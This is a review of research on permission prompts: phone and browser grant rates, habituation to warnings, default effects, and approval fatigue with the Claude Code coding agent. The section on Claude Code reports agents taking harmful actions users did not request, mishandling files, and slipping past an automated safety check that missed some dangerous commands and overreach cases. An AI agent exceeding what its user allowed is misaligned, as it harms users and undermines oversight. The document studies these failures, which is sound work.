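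Refusal rates ranged from 12% in the United States to 25% in Argentina, excluding Hong Kong, where the sample was small. Cao and colleagues do not attribute these differences to culture, because the $10 offered for taking part is worth more in some countries than in others and may have attracted different people. The sample was also unusual in that everyone had responded to an online advertisement, and 78% of the Americans had no education beyond high school, compared with 54% of the US population. Another 2,207 people joined but left before the 30 days ended.

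The study also seems to confirm that explaining a request first makes people more likely to grant it. People refused 7.1% of requests that came with an explanation and 15.4% of those that did not. However, apps often put the explanation on their own screen, with a "Not now" button. Someone who taps that button may never see Android's dialog, so the study did not count the tap as a refusal.

Cao and colleagues found 540 such refusals among the English-language explanations. They left these out of their main figures because only 15% of apps gave any explanation. That is reasonable for the overall refusal rate, but not for comparing requests with and without explanations. The 7.1% is based on 1,804 explanations, or about 128 refusals. Adding the 540 gives 668 refusals out of 2,344, or about 28%, nearly twice the rate for requests without an explanation. This estimate is rough, because the same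 person may have tapped "Not now" several times before agreeing, but it raises the possibility that explanations simply led people to refuse one screen earlier.

### One answer for many occasions

Suppose someone lets a weather app use her location while she checks the forecast, and the app reads her location again that night while the phone is on her bedside table. Under ask on first use, her answer covers both occasions, although she might have refused the second. In terms of contextual integrity, the circumstances have changed even though the data and the recipient are the same.

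Android now offers shorter permission grants, but a lasting one still works this way, as *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data* (2026) describes. One answer can also cover more than one kind of access, because Android groups permissions. Someone who lets an app read her calendar may also let it change entries, without another prompt. *Silent Consent, Persistent Risk* (2026) uses the term "capability drift" for the gap between what people think they approved and what an app can later do.

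In *Effect of User Expectation on Mobile App Privacy*, Mendes, Brandão and colleagues (2022) asked people for permission decisions repeatedly to measure how often their first answers failed to match their later ones. They lent 93 people in Portugal phones for at least a week, with each person's own apps installed. Whenever an app checked whether it had a sensitive permission, a dialog asked the user to allow or refuse access and to say whether they had expected the request. Although the phone reused each answer for 30 minutes, participants still answered about 25 prompts a day each, and 65,261 in total.

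Participants in Mendes and colleagues' study allowed 66% of permission requests, well below the 84% in Bonné and colleagues' study. Mendes and colleagues explain that Android's own dialog appears only when an app is on screen and does not yet have the permission. The dialog in their study also covered requests from apps that were in the background or already had the permission. Participants had not expected 46% of the requests, and they allowed only 38% of these, compared with 92% of the requests they had expected.

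In 15% of all answers, participants had allowed the same app the same permission before, so Android would have granted the request, but they refused it. This rate may not hold for other people, since about two-thirds of the participants were students and over half worked or studied in computing. The dialog also asked about their expectations, which may have made them stricter. Some of the checks would not have led the app to collect any data.

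### A phone that learns what its owner would say

If asking every time is impossible and asking once is inaccurate, the phone could try to predict the user's answer. In *Contextualizing Privacy Decisions for Better Prediction (and Protection)*, Wijesekera, Reardon and colleagues (2018) built such a system and tested it for a week on 37 people's main phones.

The phone started with a model trained on the decisions of 131 people from an earlier study. It then asked its new owner 12 questions, at most four a day, about accesses that apps had just attempted. After that, it allowed or refused access automatically, based on which app requested the data, the type of data, which app was on screen and whether the user could tell that the requesting app was running. It asked again only when the model's prediction was uncertain, and four people each got one such question. When it refused access, it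 usually gave the app harmless fake data, such as a recording of whale song in place of microphone input, so that the app would not crash.

To test the model, the researchers kept asking participants what they wanted and compared their answers with its predictions. They also measured the error rate of ask-on-first-use by checking how often a person's first answer about an app and a permission matched her later ones. The table shows the results for both methods, and for a more powerful model that the researchers later ran on the same data. The F-score runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a method catches most of the allowed (or refused) requests with few false alarms.

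| | Ask on first use | Model on the phone | Model run afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median error rate | 20% | About 10% | About 5% |
| F-score for requests people allowed | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| F-score for requests people refused | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.51 |

The 75% reduction in errors reported in the paper's abstract is for the model run afterwards. The model that made decisions on the phones halved errors, and a software fault limited its test to 31 people. It needed 12 questions, compared with a median of 15 prompts under ask-on-first-use.

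The improvement was mostly in predicting what people would allow. Both models were only slightly better than ask on first use at predicting refusals, which matter most for privacy. Participants refused 24% of all prompts, so a phone that allowed everything would have been right about 76% of the time. The 80% accuracy of ask on first use is poor compared with that baseline, and the model's 90% is less impressive than it first seems.

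A changed answer also need not mean a changed preference, because people sometimes tap the wrong button or answer carelessly. Suppose someone always has the same preference but gives the wrong answer one time in nine. Her first answer would disagree with a later one in 2 × 1/9 × 8/9 of cases, or about 20%. A model that always predicted her real preference would still disagree with about 11% of her answers. These figures are very close to the results for ask on first use and for the model on the phone, so random slips could explain both results.

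At least some of the changed answers probably depended on the circumstances, since no model can predict random slips and the model run afterwards had an error rate of only 5%. Mendes and colleagues' finding that people mostly refused what they had not expected also supports this.

In the exit interviews, 31% of participants also did not know that their answer to Android's usual dialog applied to later accesses. One had "expected permissions to be for just that one use." Ask on first use fails for such people even if their preferences never change, because the phone records a lasting permission that they did not mean to give.

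Newer research replaces the training questions with a written description of what the user wants, an approach that researchers are also testing for AI agents. In *Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?* (2025), participants wrote a statement about their privacy preferences and decided on permissions for smartphone apps. The researchers compared a language model's decisions with and without the statement. The participants made their decisions in an online study, whereas refusing in the 2018 trial actually withheld the data.

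### Explanations on the web

The largest field study of rationales concerns websites on desktop computers. In *Permission Rationales in the Web Ecosystem*, Elbitar, Khodayari and colleagues (2025) started with over 770,000 pages where Chrome users had seen permission prompts, and found rationales on about 85,000 of them. They could match rationales with Chrome's records of what users did in the four weeks to 8 August 2024 for only 2,687 sites when studying the wording and 242 when studying the visual design.

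People allow far fewer requests on the web than on their phones. On the median page without a rationale text, they allowed 15% of prompts, refused 8%, closed 31% without deciding and ignored 35%. One reason is that many of the prompts were for notifications, which people allowed much less often than location, camera or microphone. Another may be that Chrome's prompt lets people keep using the page, whereas an Android dialog blocks the app until they respond. Part of the high grant rate on phones could therefore come from people who would have ignored the request if they could.

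After adjusting for permission type, the researchers found that positively worded messages were associated with a grant rate 18 percentage points higher than no message, and neutral ones with a rate 8 points higher. Visual design was associated with larger increases, of 41 points for overlays that covered the page before or during the prompt and 33 points for full-screen messages. Some overlays stayed on screen until the user answered, so the increase may reflect pressure as much as information.

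Offering an alternative, such as typing in an address instead of sharing a location, was associated with a grant rate 9 points lower. This is probably good for users, who can get what they came for without giving up the data, though a website might count it as a failure.

Some Chrome users also answered questions about how annoying a prompt was and how easy they found the decision. The wording of the rationale made no significant difference to either. When a site showed its own dialog before the browser's prompt, people were more annoyed and found the decision harder, even though they granted permission more often.

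The rationales may not have caused these differences, because sites that use them may differ from other sites in purpose and reputation. The researchers collected the pages about 18 months before the Chrome data, and some may have changed in between. The figures also leave out anyone who turned away at the site's own message and so never saw Chrome's prompt, a gap shared with Cao and colleagues' comparison.

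### Does an 84% grant rate mean that people agree?

A high grant rate could mean that people want what the app offers, that they have given up resisting, or that they are not paying attention. The field studies contain some evidence for each.

There is fairly strong evidence that people actually agree to the permissions they grant. In 68% of the grants Bonné and colleagues asked about, people wanted a feature that needed the permission. They also refused unexpected requests more often, which they could not have done if they had tapped "Allow" without looking. Even people who care a lot about privacy may have good reasons to allow most requests. Cao and colleagues found that participants with strong privacy concerns were somewhat better at predicting what apps would request, and suggest that some of them choose their apps carefully, so they have less to refuse.

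Resignation accounts for a smaller share. People minded 10% of the grants they had just made, and in 24% of cases one of their reasons was that the app would not work otherwise. That reason can also be sensible, since a map app needs a location to give directions. In the 2018 trial, 14% of participants felt helpless whatever they answered, because they assumed apps would get their data anyway.

Inattention is the hardest to measure. For 10% of grants, people said they had wanted the dialog to go away, and for 2% they said they did not know they had allowed anything. These figures are probably too low, because someone who tapped without thinking can still pick a plausible reason from a list, and people who know a question may follow are likely to pay more attention. *Mobile App Runtime Permissions and the Privacy Paradox* (2026), which tracked the decisions of 525 Chinese Android users for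 two weeks, notes that prompts interrupt people in the middle of a task. People may therefore least want to stop and think when they best understand why an app needs the data.

Users seem to remember little about many of their permission decisions. Prange, Knierim and colleagues (2024), in *I do (not) need that Feature!*, studied 132 Android users' awareness of the permissions on their phones. Awareness was low, according to Winterhalter, Moreno and colleagues in *PermWatch*. In *Stuck in the Permissions With You*, 57.9% of users had never withdrawn a permission. Some saw no reason to, while others did not know how or had never thought of it, so leaving a permission in place is not good evidence that a user wants it.

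When people allow access, they are probably agreeing in most cases to the feature they are about to use, but not necessarily to everything else the permission allows. In Cao and colleagues' study, people would have preferred a temporary permission in 24% of the cases where they allowed access. Android 10 had just introduced the option to allow location access only while an app is in use, and people chose this option for two-thirds of the location grants on phones with that version.

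That also limits what we can infer from the 84% about phones today. The figure dates from when Android users could only grant lasting permission or refuse. People can now grant much less access and still count as having allowed the request.

Employees of Google, which makes Android and Chrome, co-wrote four of these studies: those by Bonné, Cao and Prange and their colleagues, and the one on web rationales. Bonné and colleagues recruited through Google's database of volunteers, and the web study relied on Chrome's records. This gave researchers data that outsiders rarely get, but Google has an interest in showing that its prompts work. The two studies by Wijesekera and colleagues and the one by Mendes and colleagues had no Google authors and are more critical of Android. But they also covered later accesses, so their different conclusions may have nothing to do with who employed the researchers.

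All these studies probably miss the people who have the most trouble with permissions. *(Mis-)Informed Consent* (2026) examined loan apps and users with limited literacy. Of its participants, 28 did not recall an app asking them for permission, and 19 did not know why apps ask. Some relied on the person who had set up the app for them and told them their data were safe.

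## What happens when people are asked again and again

People who repeatedly see the same kind of permission request may pay less attention to it, allow it more often, or make worse decisions about it. Each effect can occur without the others. For example, a user who recognises a camera request at a glance barely reads it but may still answer correctly. A user tired of requests from websites may start refusing all of them, including a few she would have wanted to allow.

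Each effect requires a different kind of study. To measure attention, researchers can track people's eyes or test whether they notice that a message has changed. To measure changes in grant rates, they can compare early answers with later ones or, better, randomly assign some people to see more requests than others. In a field experiment on website consent banners, showing the banners more often did not change people's choices. To show that decisions have become worse, researchers need requests with a known right answer, such as one that participants themselves agree they should refuse.

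Repeated requests can affect how people respond in several ways. Habituation is a weaker response to a particular stimulus after repeated exposure, so changing a request's appearance should restore some of the response. Consent fatigue is a decline in attention caused by the number of requests, whatever they look like, so the obvious remedy is to ask less often. People may also conclude from experience that the requests are harmless. This is a judgement rather than a lapse of attention, and it may be correct.

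### Measuring attention

In *Trained to accept?*, Böhme and Köpsell (2010) tested twelve versions of a consent dialog on 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. People consented less often when the request was polite or the button text made clear that they had a choice. They accepted the dialog more readily the more it looked like a software licence agreement. The researchers used response times and visits to the help page to tell careful answers from automatic ones. They concluded that years of compulsory licence agreements had trained people to click through anything similar.

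That conclusion is plausible, but the experiment did not vary how many licence agreements participants had seen. The effect of polite wording also need not come from habit, since politeness may simply make a permission look optional, as Elbitar, Hart and Bugiel suspected.

*Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) lists eleven earlier studies of habituation to security warnings, seven of which inferred habituation from people's behaviour, an indirect measure. Two of the others, by Bravo-Lillo and colleagues, tested attention more directly. In 2013, they showed people the same dialog many times in quick succession and then changed its text. Only 14% noticed immediately. A year later, they varied how often the dialog appeared and found that frequent exposure cut the share of people who noticed the change to a third.

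Brain scans can detect habituation even when people have nothing to decide, because the brain responds less strongly to an image it has already processed. *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues, 2015) found a sharp drop in activity in visual areas the second time people saw a warning, and further drops after that. Eye tracking can also detect habituation, because people look at fewer points in a picture they remember. Warnings that changed their appearance held attention better than warnings that did not, both in the brain scans and in the eye-tracking study *Your Memory is Working Against You* (Anderson, Jenkins and colleagues, 2016).

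Those experiments each took a single session. Vance and colleagues combined the two methods and followed 15 people for five days. Each day, the participants lay in a scanner and looked at 260 images for three seconds each. These included 40 security warnings, each shown four times. Half of the warnings always looked the same, while the other half varied, appearing with a symbol, on a red background, with a jiggle or with a zoom. The researchers also included pictures of ordinary software, some of them new each day. A tired person would pay less attention to the new pictures too, so comparing them with the warnings separates habituation from tiredness.

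As people saw repeated warnings, their brain activity and eye movements declined both within each session and over the week. They looked at an average of 9.1 points in a warning on the first day and 7.4 on the fifth. Their attention only partly recovered overnight. Changing how a warning looked slowed the decline but did not stop it or improve the overnight recovery.

This is good evidence that attention falls, but only limited evidence about decisions. People don't see 160 warnings in 15 minutes outside a laboratory, and participants only had to rate how serious each one seemed. Vance and colleagues point out that people might pay less attention to a warning because they already know what it means, and still respond correctly.

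### Three weeks of app warnings

To find out, the same researchers asked 134 students to install and rank three Android apps on their own phones every weekday for three weeks. The apps came from a store that the researchers had built but pretended not to control. Before each installation, the store listed the permissions the app wanted. Students saw an average of 4.7 of these lists a day. About a third of the lists contained a risky permission: charging the user's credit card, deleting photos, recording sound at any time or selling browsing data.

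The researchers told students not to install such apps and warned that they might lose course credit if they reviewed too many of them. A quiz checked that students knew which permissions were risky. At the end, students rated their concern about these permissions at 6.0 out of 7 on average, compared with 2.0 for the harmless ones. Installing a risky app was a mistake by the researchers' standard and, judging by those ratings, by the students' own.

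The analysis covers the 102 students who took part for at least seven days. One group always saw the same design, and the other saw a design that kept changing. At first, both groups correctly refused 87% of the risky apps. After three weeks, the group with the fixed design refused 55% of them, and the group with the changing design refused 76%.

The decline per warning was tiny. In the researchers' statistical model, each additional warning multiplied the odds of a correct refusal by about 0.973 with the fixed design and 0.988 with the changing one. But students saw about 71 warnings each. A refusal rate of 87% means odds of about 6.7 to 1, and

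6.7 × 0.973⁷¹ ≈ 0.96,

which is a refusal rate of about 49%. The same calculation with 0.988 gives about 74%. Both are close to what the students actually did. A break of a day or more roughly doubled the odds that a student would refuse the next risky app, although this result was only just statistically significant.

Decisions got worse over the three weeks, but habituation may not be the only reason. The researchers randomly assigned the design of the warnings, not their number. Nothing bad happened to students who installed risky apps, so they may have learned that the warnings were false alarms. They may also have lost interest in the task, since each refusal meant finding another app to review. Vance and colleagues acknowledge the false-alarm explanation, but reply that students with the changing design had the same experience and still refused more often. That is a fair argument about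 the 21-point gap between the groups, but it does not explain the 11-point fall among students whose warnings kept changing.

A changing design also has a cost, because users may find it harder to recognise a system dialog that looks different each time.

### Asking less in Chrome

Google has tried to reduce interruptions. In *Shhh...be quiet!* (2021), Bilogrevic, Engedy and colleagues at Google reported that notification requests made up 74% of permission prompts in Chrome in March 2020. Users allowed only 10% of these notification requests on desktop and 21% on Android. Notification requests were both the most frequent and the least accepted, so repetition does not always lead people to agree.

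The team designed a quiet prompt, a small crossed-out bell that users can click if they want notifications and ignore if they don't. When the researchers showed it for every request to samples of people using a test version of Chrome, grants fell by 79% to 98%, depending on the design. Presumably some of the people who didn't click the bell didn't really want notifications and others never noticed it, but the researchers could not tell the two groups apart. Microsoft nevertheless adopted the quiet prompt for all users of its Edge browser, on every website.

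Google used it more selectively, on websites whose requests people refused unusually often and for users who had refused three requests in a row within 28 days. The researchers tested this system for ten days on more than 40 million users, half of whom kept the ordinary prompt throughout. The table shows the average user's responses. In the remaining cases, users closed the prompt without answering.

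| Response to notification requests | Android, ordinary prompt | Android, new system | Desktop, ordinary prompt | Desktop, new system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allowed | 20.1% | 19.1% | 10.0% | 9.8% |
| Refused | 56.1% | 38.5% | 14.5% | 11.5% |
| Ignored | 4% | 20% | 39.6% | 44.4% |

People had to refuse much less often and allowed almost as many requests as before. This is probably a net benefit, since most users got the same result with less effort. Part of the change on Android is mechanical, though, because the ordinary prompt there blocked the page until the user answered. The researchers also did not test whether people read the remaining prompts more carefully, which we would expect them to do if consent fatigue is the problem.

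Google's rules for when to use the quiet prompt affected few requests, so it replaced the rule based on three refusals with a model that predicts whether the user will allow a request. *Don't Interrupt Me* (Harbach, Bilogrevic and colleagues, 2024) describes the model, which runs on the user's device. It relies mainly on her answers over the past 28 days and on whether she clicked or typed just before the request appeared. Chrome uses it only for users who have seen at least four ordinary prompts in that period. On desktop computers, the model handled 43% of notification requests and quieted 96% of those. It handled 24% of location requests and quieted 81% of those.

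Users did not allow 99% of the requests that the model had quieted. This figure may overstate how well the model predicted what users wanted, because people rarely allow a prompt they overlook, even if they want the feature. Harbach and colleagues recognise that the figure reflects both what people wanted and whether they managed to act on it. In their survey of 13,109 Chrome users who had just received a quieted request, 51% had not noticed it.

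Most respondents approved of the idea, and 84% of those asked found it at least moderately helpful. But 25% said they were very or extremely likely to allow the request that Chrome had just quieted, and only 40% had a useful idea of how. The researchers suggest that people may overstate such intentions in surveys, but some may also have wanted the feature and been unable to find the button. Only 1.3% of the people invited took the survey, so the percentages may not hold for other users.

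Google has continued in this direction. TechRadar's *Despise internet pop-ups?* (2025) reports a test in which the company's small language model, Gemini Nano, helps predict the user's answer. Venkat's *Chrome for Android tests gesture-only permission prompts to block notification popups* (2026) describes another, in which websites can show a full prompt only after the user has interacted with the page.

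### Approving what a coding agent does

AI coding agents can ask for permission far more often than websites. Claude Code, made by the AI company Anthropic, edits files and runs commands on a developer's computer. In manual mode it asks for approval first, which can mean dozens or hundreds of decisions a day. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approved 93% of these requests and attributes this to "approval fatigue". Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%.

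A high approval rate alone is weak evidence that developers approve requests carelessly, because most of what a coding agent wants to do is harmless. Suppose 10 of an agent's 1,000 requests are dangerous. A careful developer refuses all 10, along with 20 harmless ones she considers a waste of time. A careless developer refuses 30 at random, which on average include only 0.3 dangerous requests. Both developers approve 97% of requests. Anthropic concedes that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, but argues that such a high rate still suggests many people click by reflex.

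Its better evidence is that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, so they evidently don't accept everything. But a plan can be unsatisfactory in many ways without being dangerous, and users may reject one just to ask for a revision. A command to list the files in a folder gives a developer much less to object to. The difference between 39% and 3% therefore reflects both how much attention people pay and what they are judging.

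Many users also arrange not to be asked. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets certain commands run without approval. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission prompts switched off. This shows that people find the prompts burdensome, but they may still care what the agent does. An earlier Anthropic study, which Digital Watch summarised in *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* (2026), found that experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt the agent more often. They may be watching the work as a whole instead of checking every step.

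Researchers outside Anthropic have found similar habits. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents gave such approvals more often than those who did not, so knowing the danger is evidently not enough to make people check. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), which interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed another 115, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference, and that software should not treat it as a standing instruction.

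Unclear prompts are also part of the problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking, and 31 involved prompts that did not make clear what would happen. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but the script could contain anything, so a developer could read the prompt carefully and still not know how to answer. Incident reports cannot show how often people approve actions safely, but these cases suggest that reducing the number of prompts would not be enough if the remaining ones were just as unclear.

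### A dangerous command among routine ones

Anthropic tested whether people would refuse a dangerous permission request. A research company recruited 1,053 paid professional testers to work with Claude Code in a practice environment. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, but not what for. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, and 143 of the testers (13.6%) refused it.

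Anthropic then ran the same commands through the automated check in Claude Code's "auto mode". In this mode, a separate AI model reviews the agent's actions, lets those it judges safe go ahead and blocks those it judges risky. The check blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often only one of the two caught the command, which is enough to fill in the whole table:

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
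|---|---|---|---|
| Person refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If the check had run first and the testers had then reviewed whatever it allowed, the two together would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%. The human review would have added just over half a percentage point. The testers refused only 6 of the 116 commands that the check missed, or 5%, compared with 15% of the ones it caught. If their mistakes had been unrelated to the check's, they would have refused about 16 of the 116. Some commands were probably hard for both to recognise, so a tired human reviewer adds less protection after the check than one would expect from the overall refusal rate of 13.6%.

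The table does not show false alarms, because every command in it was dangerous. A check that blocked everything would have scored 100%. In an earlier test on 10,000 actions from its employees' work, Anthropic found that the check blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. That version missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone further than the user wanted.

In the same experiment, testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more other prompts. Refusing was the right answer, so the later decisions were worse, not just less attentive. But Anthropic does not say whether it randomly assigned when the command appeared. If it did not, testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have differed from the rest, for instance by clicking faster or having a different kind of task. As with the students'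 apps, testers may also have concluded from 50 harmless requests that the next would be harmless too.

About 83% of testers approved the dangerous command even when it came early in the session, so repetition within the session cannot explain most of the failures. The testers may have already formed a habit of approving prompts after years of seeing similar ones, not understood the command, or not cared what happened in a practice environment.

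That last possibility limits how far the 13.6% applies to ordinary work. The testers had no code of their own to lose and might have been more careful with a real project, but knowing they were being evaluated could also have made them more careful than usual. Anthropic was also testing its own product, and it benefits commercially when agents can work longer without stopping. The experiment measured harm rather than privacy, which is easier to score than most permission decisions because almost everyone would refuse a command that destroys their work, while people can reasonably disagree about whether an app should have their location.

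Anthropic supplemented the experiment with real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. An AI model judged that 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The stakes in these sessions were real, but auto mode was still optional, so the two groups may have had different users and different kinds of work. The percentages also depend on what the safety systems flagged. Flagging more harmless sessions in auto mode, for example, would by itself lower that mode's rate.

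### Replacing the prompt with a check

On 7 August 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in Claude Code. From 14 August, new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans started in auto mode unless the user or an administrator had set a different one. Enterprise customers could still choose whether to turn it on, although Anthropic planned to change their default later. If auto mode's check blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

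In an update on 22 October, Anthropic said auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most of its Claude apps the following week, again on the Pro, Max and Team plans. The published data cover only Claude Code. A developer who approves shell commands all day may behave differently from someone who occasionally lets an assistant send an email, so the 13.6% figure is weak evidence of how well people review requests in the other apps.

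Anthropic compares auto mode with review by a typical user rather than a careful one. When it introduced auto mode, it wrote that the change was arguably a step backwards for anyone who checked every action. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. A default has to suit people who will never look at the setting, and auto mode's check is probably safer for those who approve nearly everything. Careful reviewers need to know that the default has changed.

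Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI tools, accepts that constantly asking people to confirm actions doesn't keep them safe. But in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), he pointed out that the check had still missed 11% of the dangerous commands, and asked for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's safety claims. His objection when auto mode first appeared was more basic. In *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), he argued that AI-based protections are unpredictable by nature, and that agents should run by default in a sandbox, which sets fixed limits on the files and network connections they can reach.

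A sandbox protects people even when they are not paying attention, and it does not depend on a model's judgement of each command. It also does not rely on users to write good rules in advance. In Yan's *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), user-written rules blocked less overreach than either case-by-case approval or automated review. According to Anthropic, the drawback is that someone has to configure the sandbox for each new thing the agent needs to do, and any task that needs network access breaks the isolation.

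## Experiments on defaults and how large their effects are

Anthropic's change to Claude Code matters because many people keep the setting they start with. Researchers have long tried to measure this tendency, and one early study tested it on the simple privacy choice of whether to let someone contact you again.

### Permission to send more surveys

Johnson, Bellman and Lohse (2002), in *Defaults, Framing and Privacy*, asked 277 people taking an online health survey whether they would accept invitations to more surveys. Each person saw one of four versions of a tick box, chosen at random. 48.2% agreed when they had to tick "Notify me about more health surveys" to accept, compared with 96.3% when they had to tick "Do NOT notify me about more health surveys" to refuse.

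Those are the usual forms of opt-in and opt-out, and they differ in wording as well as in default. To separate the two, the researchers gave the other participants the same sentences with the box already ticked. Agreement was 73.8% with the positive sentence and 69.2% with the negative one. Under either wording, making agreement the default raised it by about 26 points. Inattention cannot fully explain this, since nearly half the people in the opt-in version ticked the box.

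A second experiment, with 235 people, replaced the box with "Yes" and "No" buttons. Some people saw one answer preselected, and the rest had to choose an answer before they could finish. *Defaults versus framing* (Chandrashekar, Adelina and colleagues, 2023) repeated this experiment with 1,920 Americans from Mechanical Turk, with an analysis registered in advance. The table shows the share who agreed to further contact in each study.

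| Wording and preselected answer | 2002 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| "Notify me", refusal preselected | 59.9% | 88.6% |
| "Notify me", nothing preselected | 88.5% | 93.4% |
| "Notify me", agreement preselected | 89.2% | 93.1% |
| "Do NOT notify me", refusal preselected | 44.2% | 33.6% |
| "Do NOT notify me", nothing preselected | 70.8% | 25.3% |
| "Do NOT notify me", agreement preselected | 76.9% | 27.6% |

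In the 2002 study, people who had to choose answered much like those with agreement preselected. If a forced choice best shows what people wanted, the opt-in default kept about 29 in 100 people from getting invitations they would have accepted, while the opt-out default signed up almost nobody against their wishes. Johnson and colleagues warn against applying this to privacy in general, because their participants had just volunteered for a survey. Where most people would refuse if they had to choose, the same reasoning favours an opt-in default.

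The default effect on further contact did not replicate. Averaged over both wordings, 60.5% agreed to contact when agreement was preselected and 61.1% when refusal was. Wording had a much larger effect, with 91.7% agreeing when the sentence was positive and 28.9% when it was negative.

Chandrashekar and colleagues also repeated a well-known organ donation experiment with the same people, and this time the default effect replicated. Participants imagined moving to a new state and registering there. When being a donor was the default, 73.5% chose it, compared with 62.5% when it was not. The original figures were 82% and 42%, so the effect in the replication was about a quarter as large in percentage points.

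The failed replication is weaker evidence against default effects than it looks. Under the positive wording, preselecting agreement multiplied the odds of agreeing by about 1.7, much the same as for organ donation. It raised agreement by only 4.5 percentage points because nearly everyone on Mechanical Turk, where people take surveys for money, wanted more surveys anyway. This comparison is itself weak evidence, since it rests on the difference between about 22 and 37 refusals and the researchers had not planned it.

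The negative wording may simply have confused people. The screen first asked whether they would be interested in hearing about other surveys, and then showed "Do NOT notify me" with the two buttons. Anyone who clicked "Yes" in answer to the first question counted as refusing. Suppose three-quarters of people answered as if the word "NOT" were missing. If 91.7% really wanted the surveys, the share recorded as agreeing would be

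0.25 × 91.7% + 0.75 × 8.3% ≈ 29%,

which is almost exactly what the researchers found. About half the participants also answered a version that offered information on organ donation. There, 24.9% agreed under the positive wording and 64.6% under the negative one, a reversal that the same assumption predicts fairly well (62.5%). Chandrashekar and colleagues consider confusion unlikely, partly because the original study used the same wording and did find a default effect. But if most people misread the question, half of the data says little about defaults. The paper is also inconsistent about the organ-donation version: its abstract reports no default effect, while its results give 50.2% agreement under opt-out and 37.3% under opt-in.

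### Why people keep a preset answer

Researchers usually offer three explanations, which often operate together but make different predictions.

One explanation is that people keep a default because leaving it takes effort. If so, a default should hold better the harder it is to leave, and should have no effect when every answer takes the same number of clicks. In *When Nudges Fail*, the law professor Lauren Willis (2013) describes a 2011 study in which researchers watched privacy-conscious internet users try to opt out of tracking. None opted out as fully as they wanted, though most believed they had. Effort is a less convincing explanation for the 2002 experiment, where leaving the default took one click.

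People may also read the default as a recommendation. If so, it should influence them even when changing it takes no effort, and most strongly when they trust whoever chose it. It should lose that influence once they learn that the company earns more if they keep the default.

The third explanation is that people treat the preset as something they already have. People generally weigh losses more heavily than equal gains, so giving up a setting feels worse than never having had it. This explanation predicts that people will be more likely to keep a default if its description makes switching sound like a loss, and even more likely after they have had it for a while.

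Car insurance is an example with real money at stake. Drivers in Pennsylvania had a fuller right to sue after an accident by default and could give it up for a lower premium, but 75% kept it. Drivers in New Jersey had to pay extra for that right, and only 20% did. Drivers may have been reluctant to give up a right they already had, but they may also have avoided the effort of changing the default or taken it as a recommendation. Drivers in the two states may also have differed in other ways.

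People's own accounts also point to several reasons for staying with a default. Willis cites a survey of employees who had kept the default in their retirement plan. Of these, 37.9% said they had never got around to choosing, 20% thought their employer endorsed the default, and 19% had not known that they could leave it. She also cites a 2008 experiment by Agnew and colleagues in which the default had little or no effect. Leaving it was easy, nobody had spent time in it, and nothing suggested that it was advice. A 2019 meta-analysis of 58 studies, which Chandrashekar and colleagues cite, found larger effects where people could see the default as a recommendation or as the status quo.

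Why people keep a default matters for judging whether they decide better. Someone who keeps it only because the settings are hard to find may want a different setting. If she keeps it because she takes it as a recommendation, how well she does depends on whether the company chose it in her interest. If the default has changed what she prefers, her keeping it is poor evidence that it was right for her, because she might have grown equally attached to the opposite setting.

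### From effect sizes to percentages

The 2019 meta-analysis covered defaults of every kind, from insurance to energy, with 73,675 participants. On average, defaults shifted people's choices by 0.68 standard deviations (*d* = 0.68). *Privacy nudges for disclosure of personal information* (Ioannou, Tussyadiah and colleagues, 2021) pooled 54 papers on nudges, which are changes to how choices are presented that leave every option open. The average effect was *g* = 0.32, where *g* is *d* with a small correction for small samples.

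For a yes-or-no decision, a standard formula converts *d* into an odds ratio:

odds ratio = e^(π*d*/√3) ≈ e^(1.81*d*).

If half of people agree without the nudge, the odds are 1 to 1. An effect of 0.68 multiplies those odds by e^1.23, or about 3.43, so 77% agree (3.43 ÷ 4.43). An effect of 0.32 multiplies them by about 1.79, so 64% agree. If only 10% would otherwise agree, the same two effects raise the share to about 28% and 17%. Applying the formula in reverse to the 2023 organ-donation result gives a *d* of about 0.28, well under half the average for defaults.

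These averages do not show that defaults are twice as powerful as other privacy nudges, because they come from different decisions and different kinds of study. Ioannou and colleagues compared types of nudge within privacy research:

| Type of privacy nudge | Average effect (*g*) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Incentives | 0.42 | 0.14 to 0.70 |
| Defaults | 0.41 | 0.24 to 0.59 |
| Presentation, such as warnings and visual cues | 0.33 | 0.24 to 0.42 |
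| Information | 0.18 | 0.06 to 0.31 |

The differences between the types were not statistically significant. Defaults may well have a larger effect than information, but only four of the 78 papers in the wider review studied defaults on their own, which is too few to tell.

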